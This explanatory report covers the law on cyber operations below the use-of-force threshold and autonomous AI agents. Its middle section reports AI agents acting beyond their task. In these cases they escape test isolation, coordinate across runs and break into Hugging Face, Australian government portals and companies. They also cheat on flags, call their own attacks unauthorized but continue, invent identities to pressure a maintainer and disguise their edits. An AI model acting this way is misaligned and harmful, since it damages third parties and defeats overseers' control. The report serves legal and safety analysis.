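# Autonomous cyber agents below the use-of-force threshold

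## The grey zone, its legal thresholds and autonomous cyber agents

The grey zone is hostile conduct by a state that goes beyond ordinary diplomacy or competition but stays below what counts as a use of force under international law. In computer networks, it includes spying, deleting data, shutting down services and sabotaging equipment on a modest scale. The phrase comes from strategists and has no fixed legal meaning. Some grey-zone acts are lawful, some are plainly unlawful, and governments disagree about many of the rest.

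For most of the internet's history, people carried out these operations by hand or wrote programs that followed fixed rules. AI agents can now do much of the work with little direction, and some have broken into real systems that nobody told them to enter. This matters legally because several of the relevant rules depend on what a state intended or knew, and an agent may take a harmful step that no person chose.

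### The ladder of thresholds

International law has no single test for hostile acts. It has several rules, each with its own threshold, and they can stand roughly as a ladder. From the bottom:

1. Espionage. No general rule of international law forbids states to spy on each other in peacetime, although a particular method of spying may break some other rule.
2. Violation of sovereignty. Many states hold that a cyber operation is unlawful simply because it violates another state's territorial sovereignty or interferes with its governmental functions. Other states doubt that any such free-standing rule exists.
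3. Prohibited intervention. A state may not coerce another state in matters which that state is entitled to decide freely, such as the choice of its government.
4. Use of force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits it, and the usual test for a cyber operation is "scale and effects", which compares the operation's consequences with those of a physical attack. This rung is the upper limit of the grey zone.
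5. Armed attack. This is the trigger for self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, and most states reserve it for the graver uses of force.

The ladder is a simplification, because the top two rungs depend on harm while intervention depends on coercion. An operation that quietly altered an election result could be a prohibited intervention without damaging any machines, and one that ruined ten thousand office computers might not coerce anyone.

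The thresholds matter mainly because they determine how the victim may respond. A state may respond to an unfriendly but lawful act only with steps that are themselves lawful, such as expelling diplomats. If the act is unlawful, the state may also take countermeasures, which would otherwise break the law but must stay short of force and aim to make the wrongdoer stop or make reparation. Only an armed attack permits force in self-defence. A government that wants to hurt a rival without inviting a military reply therefore has good reason to stay below the threshold of armed attack, and to keep its rival unsure which thresholds it has crossed.

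An operation below the use-of-force threshold can still be unlawful. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) trace four years of negotiations on this point in *International law*, a chapter in a volume from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). They found that states could broadly agree that conduct below the threshold may still be contrary to principles such as sovereignty and non-intervention. States that regard sovereignty as a binding rule and states that do not could both accept this wording because it refers to "principles".

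### Borders and networks

Lawyers built most of these rules around soldiers, ships and aircraft, which are in one place at a time and cross borders visibly. In a network intrusion, an operator in one country can rent a server in a second, use it to log in to a machine in a third, and copy files stored in a fourth. Gronke and Steinbrecher record that governments agree each state has jurisdiction over the network infrastructure in its own territory. It is much less clear how much a remote intruder must do to a machine in that territory before the intruder's state has wronged the other state.

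Harm is also hard to measure. An operation can stop hardware from working for a day without damaging it. The law for wartime is older and more detailed, but even there states have not agreed on whether loss of functionality, corrupted data or denied access amounts to an attack, as Jeff Biller notes in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), an outlook on the law of cyber operations in armed conflict. Biller describes the law of armed conflict as a framework for "human-paced, physically destructive warfare" that must now cover conflict at machine speed.

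An intruder who can read the files on a control server can often shut that server down as well, whereas a spy satellite cannot switch off the power station it photographs. A defender who discovers the intrusion can see the intruder's access but has to guess what they plan to do with it. The intruder has usually hidden their identity too, so the defender may also have to guess who they are.

### Where the law is found

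No treaty deals specifically with what states may do to each other's networks. The main written source of law is the UN Charter of 1945, whose provisions on force, self-defence and the peaceful settlement of disputes are general enough to cover means nobody had thought of then. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Applicability of international law*, a page in a public database of government statements, includes Australia's 2020 position that the Charter and associated customary law apply to activities in cyberspace, and a similar 2024 affirmation by the African Union.

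Customary international law is the other main source, and most of the rules for the lower legal thresholds come from it. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it. Both the practice and the belief are hard to observe in cyber operations. States that break into networks seldom admit it, and states that detect a break-in sometimes keep quiet to avoid revealing how they noticed. When they do complain, they often call the act irresponsible or malicious without naming the rule it broke.

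This is why much of the discussion relies on national positions, in which each government publishes how it thinks international law applies to cyber operations. UNIDIR's *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024), a guide for governments that want to write one, describes domestic uses, such as giving officials a basis for classifying an incident and choosing a response. It also notes that positions can contribute to the development of international law.

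The legal weight of states' positions on cyber operations is uncertain. A position may be evidence of how a state interprets the UN Charter or of what it believes customary law requires, or it may be closer to a statement of policy. If the government does not say which, others have to guess. *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions*, in Scottish Legal News, covers a study that recommends states reduce this uncertainty.

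*The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that 37 states, fewer than one in five UN members, had published positions as of October 2026. Gronke and Steinbrecher give the same total, counting 23 states by December 2021, another 12 by July 2025, and Belgium and Slovenia after that.

Two regional texts add many more states. The African Union adopted a common position in January 2024 on behalf of its 55 members, of which only Kenya has a national position of its own. The European Union's declaration followed on 18 November 2024, according to an article on NATO members' legal views in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. In 2025 the EU told the UN that more than a hundred states, counting both groups, had published views individually or collectively. That number needs some care, because states differ on the specific questions, and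 a text that 55 governments can all accept is bound to be less specific than one that a single foreign ministry drafts for itself.

Most people turn to the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) for questions that states' positions don't cover. In it, independent experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn restated existing law as numbered rules and added commentary on the points where they disagreed. The manual is not legally binding, but governments and scholars use it constantly, sometimes only to explain why they differ from it.

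The Manual offers little help on autonomy. As Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) observe in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, its glossary acknowledges that worms and "software agents" can operate autonomously, but the Manual does not examine the legal consequences. They found the same gap among diplomats. The UN experts on autonomous weapons had studiously avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, while delegates in the UN's cyber talks had noted that autonomous features could make technology less predictable but did not pursue the subject.

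### The UN track

Those cyber talks have run in different formats since the subject reached the General Assembly's agenda in 1999. The first format was the Group of Governmental Experts, a small body of members nominated by governments. The first of the six groups ended without a report, and Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) dates the later ones to 2009–10, 2012–13, 2014–15, 2016–17 and 2019–21.

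The 2013 group of experts was the first to state explicitly that international law, and particularly the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. The 2015 group listed the principles it considered most important, including sovereign equality, non-intervention and the prohibition of force, and agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2025) calls the 2015 report perhaps the key achievement of the series because it established what diplomats now call the framework for responsible state behaviour.

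Three of the eleven norms concern restraint. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. They should not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaches their legal obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. They should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams or use their own teams to attack others.

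The other eight call for positive steps:

- cooperating to keep the use of information technology stable and secure;
- considering all the relevant information when an incident occurs, including the difficulty of attribution;
- exchanging information about criminal and terrorist use, and prosecuting it;
- respecting human rights online;
- protecting their own critical infrastructure;
- answering requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
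- keeping supply chains trustworthy;
- encouraging people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

Breaking one of these norms is not in itself unlawful, although the same act may also break a binding rule. The word "intentionally" makes the norm on critical infrastructure awkward to apply to autonomous agents, since an agent may cause damage that no official intended.

The experts of 2016–17 failed to reach consensus, partly over how the law applies. In 2019 the General Assembly opened the talks to every member state through an Open-Ended Working Group, which ran alongside the last expert group until 2021. A second working group followed and finished in July 2025. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that its debates grew far more detailed over the four years, but that little of this detail reached the agreed text. States did not reach consensus on whether sovereignty is a rule in its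 own right that a cyber operation can breach, or on the right of self-defence against cyber operations. They also did not agree on whether due diligence, the duty to take feasible steps against serious harm to other states from one's own territory, is legally binding.

These disputes reflect an older one over the need for a new treaty. Many states, including the EU's members, Australia and Japan, regard existing law as sufficient and want to work out how it applies. Russia, Iran, China, Cuba and Pakistan have argued that information technology is different enough to need a new binding treaty. Brazil and a few others hold that clarifying existing law is compatible with negotiating a treaty.

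The working group's last act was to agree on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed in resolution 80/16. The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary on 20–24 July. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation again pressed for legally binding agreements at the plenary. Two thematic groups are to do the more technical work, one on emerging threats to critical infrastructure and the other on building states' capacity. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their first meetings for 7–11 December 2026.

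It is too early to say what the new body will produce. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that it decides by consensus, which gives every state a veto, and that it lacks the expiring mandate that used to push delegations towards a text. States have also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, many of them operators and researchers with technical knowledge.

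UNIDIR's *GM summaries* record that in July, delegations including France, Japan and Brazil described artificial intelligence as a force multiplier that automates the search for vulnerabilities and speeds up malicious operations. There were also calls not to duplicate other UN talks on AI governance. EU Cyber Direct goes further and warns of "forms of autonomy that strain norms written for human-directed conduct".

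### Worms, assistants and agents

An autonomous cyber agent is software that chooses and carries out steps in a computer network without a human approving each one. Today it is usually an AI model with tools. People often confuse it with a worm or an AI assistant, but the law may well treat the three differently.

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine by fixed rules. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which investigators discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment facility. Liivoja and Väljataga call Stuxnet an autonomous cyber capability. By their account, it needed human help to get into the facility's computers, then manipulated data there without live instructions from its creators. The label is right in the sense that nobody was steering it, but its creators had specified in advance what it should look for and what it should do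 on finding it. An investigator with the code can therefore work out much of what they intended.

AI assistance is nearly the reverse, because the model may contribute a great deal of skill but a person carries out every act on the target's network. An operator asks the model to explain an error message, draft a deceptive email or suggest a way past a login page, and then decides whether to use the answer.

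An agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, revising its plan after each result. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes systems that conduct reconnaissance, identify vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and execute attacks in repeated cycles. Nobody writes the sequence of steps beforehand, and the operators may learn of it only from the logs. An investigator can therefore infer much less about intention from an agent's code than from a worm's.

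The boundaries between the three are not sharp. The same software can be an assistant at one time and an agent at another, depending on whether its operator approves each command, approves only the risky ones, monitors it and can stop it, or leaves it unattended. The more agents people run, the more likely they are to leave them unattended. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where about 17,000 people ran more than 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly ninety each, which is too many for anyone to check individual steps.

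Most current agents have the same four parts:

- The model is usually a large language model, which takes in everything known so far and produces the next step as text or code.
- The tools turn that output into action. They might include a network scanner, a command line, a web browser and a set of passwords.
- The memory holds what the agent has done and found. Part of it is the text currently in front of the model, and part may be notes in files for later use.
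- The instructions are the text in which the operator sets the goal, the permitted targets and the limits. They work on top of whatever behaviour the developer trained into the model.

A limit can be placed in more than one of these parts, and the choice matters in practice. If the limit is an instruction, such as "Do not touch systems outside this list", the model has to interpret it correctly hundreds of times in a row. A filter in the tools, for instance, can enforce the same limit by dropping all traffic to other addresses, without depending on the model's interpretation. An out-of-scope action is one that falls outside the task or the targets the agent was given.

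### An example: the electricity company in state B

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare the legal tests. States A and B are at peace. State A's cyber command sends an agent into the network of an electricity company in state B, with instructions to map the network's machines, their connections and the software they run. The operators do not approve individual steps.

| | What the agent does | What A's cyber command ordered |
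|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Copies files | Mapping the network |
| Version 2 | Copies files and disables the company's billing servers for six hours | Mapping the network |
| Version 3 | Copies files and cuts power to 40,000 homes for two hours | Mapping the network |

Version 1 is close to ordinary espionage, although some states would already ask whether the entry violated B's sovereignty. In version 2, a company loses a service for part of a day, but no equipment breaks. In version 3, the effects reach the public, and B's government will want to know whether B has suffered a use of force. Nobody in state A ordered the additional acts in versions 2 and 3, but state B cannot know this at first.

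## What autonomous agents have done in real networks

Autonomous agents have entered real networks both on purpose and by accident. In the deliberate cases, state-linked hackers aimed an agent at a target. In the accidental cases, a company or government institute was testing or training an agent, and it entered or attacked systems unrelated to the exercise. The public evidence on the accidents is much better because the organisations running the agents had detailed logs and have published a good deal of what they found in them.

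### Deliberate use by state-linked hackers

The best-known deliberate case is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic had noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, that September and assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. The group had told the agent that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

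People still chose the targets and built the system that ran the agent. They stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack or to decide which data to take. They also had to check the agent's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. The agent was autonomous because nobody approved its individual steps, although people did approve the main stages.

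Many security specialists doubted parts of the story. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure* summarises a commentary by the consultancy Thoughtworks that discusses these doubts. Critics complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could look for in their own networks. They also pointed out that the hackers relied largely on ordinary, freely available tools, and that an AI company has a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because a simple count of steps gives a routine network scan the same weight as the decision to attack a particular government agency.

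In late 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that the Russian state-linked group APT28 had used malware against Ukraine that queried a language model for commands while running. In February 2026 they reported that APT31, a group linked to China, had asked Google's Gemini model to analyse vulnerabilities and plan tests against specific American targets. Neither operation was as autonomous as the one Anthropic described, because APT28's malware used a model for a narrow task and APT31 used Gemini mostly as an assistant.

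### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI considers the most significant accident so far to be the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text called a flag. To measure the most the models could do, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

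The agents found ways to exchange messages, and they exploited previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet. Many were stuck on exercises that may have had no solution, so they looked for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had spread across several clusters of machines.

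When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it attributed the breach to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Its fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributed most of the activity to the unreleased model, a research system that OpenAI had never intended to release publicly. GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part, which included copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

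The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the software it distributes or extracted databases in bulk, but cautions that these findings cover only the logs and machines the company examined.

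The agents' written reasoning helps explain why they kept going. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. It did not, so their continued attacks on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

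Some agents recognised that they might be exceeding their task. One called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then cited the goal as a reason to continue. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Statements like these will matter in deciding what, if anything, counts as intent when no person chose the act.

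Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators made the connection the next day, and the company made it public on 21 July. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

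### Anthropic's four incidents

The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

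In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among transcripts its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic gave the model a fictional scenario and a target machine, and told it that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. Anthropic set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models had gone through Anthropic's normal safety training, but ran without the cyber safeguards it puts on its public products.

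| Model | What the agent did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials, reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Considered the possibility, rejected it and continued |
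| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this in depth when it reported the case |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to give the models the right dispositions). The models had false information about where they were, and they often wrote that everything around them was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now saw two kinds of misalignment: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they had pursued the task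 recklessly.

The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original run and edited its inputs to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from the original run, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Readings of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

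The other two models Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped on its own, which looked encouraging in July, but it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns, so the first result may have been luck.

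Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so their rate is a poor guide to how often they would attack a real system.

OpenAI had a similar accident in the testing environment of the same partner, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a model meant to have no internet access exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose name matched a fictional target. The model also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

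### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations during an evaluation run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to solve exercises on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorised.

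Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It was used in 43 of the 122 runs and misbehaved in nine of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. The numbers are small, and many of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the results are a weak basis for comparing the models.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. According to OpenAI, AISI listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. It did not tell the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

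In the most serious case, an agent that had no instructions to deceive anyone tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

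The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on the vigilance of individuals.

An error in the instructions explains some of this, because in a number of runs it led the agent to believe the exercise had no solution within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

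### Australian government websites

The Australian case is the clearest example of an agent entering a foreign government's system by accident. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research public spending on medicines. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

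This was a research task, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had asked the agents in the other cases to hack something. An agent can therefore break into a system even when its instructions contain nothing hostile.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing past agent activity |
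| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a vulnerability |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach in New York |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

According to OpenAI, the agent read portions of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or set up continuing access. Some early coverage, including the subheading of Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, referred to health care records. The article itself quotes Albanese as saying the agent accessed public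 and non-public files, and reports his statement that no personal information was exposed.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health were also affected. OpenAI did not consider the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare serious enough to disclose, because it "seemed consistent with public access". Its agents had also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website over the summer.

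The delay angered the Australian government more than the damage did. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email disclosing it. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. It said it had waited because it wanted to give a full account. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

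Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) later reviewed the episode in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. PM&C judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures for malicious attacks were well tested but not designed to identify and respond to an incident of this sort.

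### How capable the agents are

These cases vary widely in technical difficulty. Anthropic's agents used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, to enter poorly secured organisations. At Hugging Face, agents did the much harder work of finding and combining previously unknown flaws in the company's live systems without access to the source code.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls the more capable systems in this range "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". It defines them as AI systems that can conduct multi-stage cyber campaigns on their own, at a level that would rival today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated hackers. The definition requires both autonomy and skill, so it excludes a worm that merely spreads unaided and a skilled model that needs a person to run each command.

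Evaluators usually measure progress towards this with a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent must work through from first entry to final objective. One of AISI's ranges imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. More capable models have come out since, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI cites later AISI results as evidence that models can increasingly sustain complex operations over long periods.

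A range can show whether an agent can carry out a long chain of steps, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agent would fare against a defended network. AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, a security team may notice one clumsy scan, cut off the intruder and close the way in. Designers also make sure that a range has a route to the objective, which a real target may not have.

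Tests on cyber ranges can also underestimate agents. Testers usually measure one agent, or one planned team, within a fixed budget. At Hugging Face, agents from separate test runs shared discoveries and divided up the work without anyone arranging it. OpenAI concluded that this cooperation let them do much more than any one of them could have done alone.

The accidents add some patchy evidence about real defences. Hugging Face's staff and their own AI tools caught the intrusion within days. The public software repository's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. But the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, and Services Australia learned of its breach from an email.

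The Hugging Face agents come closest to the think tank's definition, since they ran a multi-stage intrusion at a high technical level without human direction. But their activity had knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services a week before the break-in, and both companies' security teams eventually noticed them. State-backed spies often need to stay in a network undetected for months, and nothing in this case suggests the agents could have done so.

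### What is not known about military use

Much less is public about armed forces and intelligence agencies. The published cases do not establish whether any military has let an agent operate in a foreign network without a person approving each step. They also do not show what limits a cyber command would set for its agents or how often its agents have exceeded them.

The available evidence is also skewed towards hackers who rent commercial models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tend to catch them because they can see how people use the models they host. This does not extend to a military that runs a model on its own computers. If the military's agent went out of scope, the victim would probably see an ordinary intrusion by an unknown attacker, and the government responsible would have little reason to explain. That government might not even know about the mistake, just as OpenAI did not know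 for 54 days that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal.

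## Where states draw the line at the use of force

When one government's agent does damage in another country's network, the most serious legal question is whether this was a use of force. The analysis starts with two articles of the UN Charter.

### Articles 2(4) and 51

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. It applies only between states, so a criminal gang's conduct breaches it only if that conduct is legally attributable to a state. Force is lawful if the state where it takes place consents, if the UN Security Council authorises it, or if it is used in self-defence.

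The UN Charter does not define force. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a page from NATO's cyber defence centre that reproduces many national positions, notes that the drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, which left out economic and political pressure. In 1996, however, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon. A cyber operation does not look like armed force, but it can have physical effects, such as opening a dam.

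When hackers, mostly working from Russian territory, disrupted Estonia's networks in 2007, lawyers were unsure whether a cyber operation could breach the ban on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The principle that it can is now settled. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of governments' views on the law of resorting to force, found no state that denies it, though states disagree about which operations breach the article.

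Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The victim may also ask other states for help, which is the legal basis of NATO's mutual defence clause. A forcible response must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than defence requires. The response may use different means from the attack, so a state may use missiles to answer a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack.

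States disagree on whether they may act in self-defence before an attack begins. Australia says they may if the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Its reason is that a devastating cyber operation might start in a split second. The African Union (2024) calls the question controversial and prefers to keep the exceptions to the ban on force narrow.

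### The Nicaragua judgment

Most of the reasoning about thresholds goes back to Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that arming and training the contras was a use of force, even though the rebels did the fighting. But it held that supplying weapons was not an armed attack. The Court distinguished armed attacks, "the most grave forms" of force, from less grave ones. It looked to an operation's "scale and effects" to separate an armed attack from a mere frontier incident.

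The Court used "scale and effects" to identify an armed attack, the upper threshold. The Tallinn Manual applies the same test to the lower threshold, the use of force, on the reasoning that every armed attack is also a use of force. Many governments now compare the scale and effects of cyber operations with those of non-cyber uses of force, and Schmitt and Pakkam found no government that objects to the test.

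Scale is roughly how much happened, and effects are what kind of harm it did. The African Union assesses scale by how long an attack lasted, what and where it hit, and which weapons it involved. It assesses effects by the extent of the damage.

The judgment also left a gap between a use of force and an armed attack. A state that suffers a lesser use of force may not reply with force, although it can use countermeasures or, in rare emergencies, plead necessity. The gap is useful because it prevents a border shooting or a small act of sabotage from becoming a legal ground for war. The drawback is that the victim has to respond with milder means than the attacker used.

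### The American view

The United States holds that the right of self-defence "potentially applies against any illegal use of force", so it does not accept that there is a gap between a use of force and an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position isolated, since no other state has publicly adopted it for cyber operations. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that a 2026 study of the allies' positions also identified the United States as the outlier.

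The United States holds that a state may respond to any cyber use of force with force, by cyber or physical means. The response must still be necessary and proportionate. If an operation caused minor damage and is plainly over, it is hard to argue that the victim needs to use force to stop it.

If a government sees no gap between a use of force and an armed attack, calling a cyber operation force makes a military response legally possible. This gives the government a reason to set the threshold high. The United States takes this view, and its examples of force are drastic: a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area, and aircraft crashes caused by disabling air traffic control. A government that recognises the gap can call sabotage of a power grid a use of force without implying that it may respond with military force.

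The difference could be dangerous in a crisis. A state might order a limited act of sabotage against the United States, believing it to be at worst a lesser use of force, and Washington might regard it as an armed attack. In 2020, the Pentagon's general counsel warned of a similar risk for American operations, which the targeted state may consider a use of force even if American lawyers conclude otherwise.

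### Three kinds of consequence

Governments agree that a cyber operation that causes physical harm can amount to a use of force. They disagree about operations that stop systems from working without damaging them, and have said little about operations that cause only economic harm.

| Position | Physical damage or injury | Loss of function without damage | Severe economic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
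| France (2019) | Force, if the effects resemble those of conventional weapons | Possible, depending on the circumstances | Possible, and could even be an armed attack |
| Netherlands (2019) | Force, if comparable to conventional force | Not addressed separately | Cannot be ruled out |
| Norway (2021) | Could clearly be force | Possible, if it severely disrupts the functioning of the state | Possible, if widespread and destabilising |
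| United Kingdom (2021) | Can be force, if the effects are the same as or similar to those of physical means | Not addressed separately | Not addressed separately |
| United States (2021) | Likely force, if it causes death, injury or significant destruction | Not addressed separately | Not addressed separately |
| African Union (2024) | Force, if comparable to a conventional act of violence | Possible, if it permanently disables critical infrastructure or civilian objects | Not addressed separately |
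| Slovenia (2026) | Ordinarily force | Possible in certain circumstances, but minor disruption is not enough | Not addressed separately |

Even for physical harm, it is unclear how much is needed for a use of force. Israel refers simply to expected physical damage, injury or death, and gives the example of making two trains collide. Poland's example is "permanent and significant" damage to a power plant. Nobody has fixed a minimum, and Finland considers it impossible to set a precise number.

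Loss of function matters more in practice because cyber operations are more likely to cause it than to break equipment. Norway goes furthest in its examples, which include using crypto viruses (malware that scrambles data) against power grids or telecommunications. Italy calls the question controversial but sees an argument for counting such operations as uses of force, since states can now interrupt essential services without destroying anything. Israel says only that there may be room to examine the matter further.

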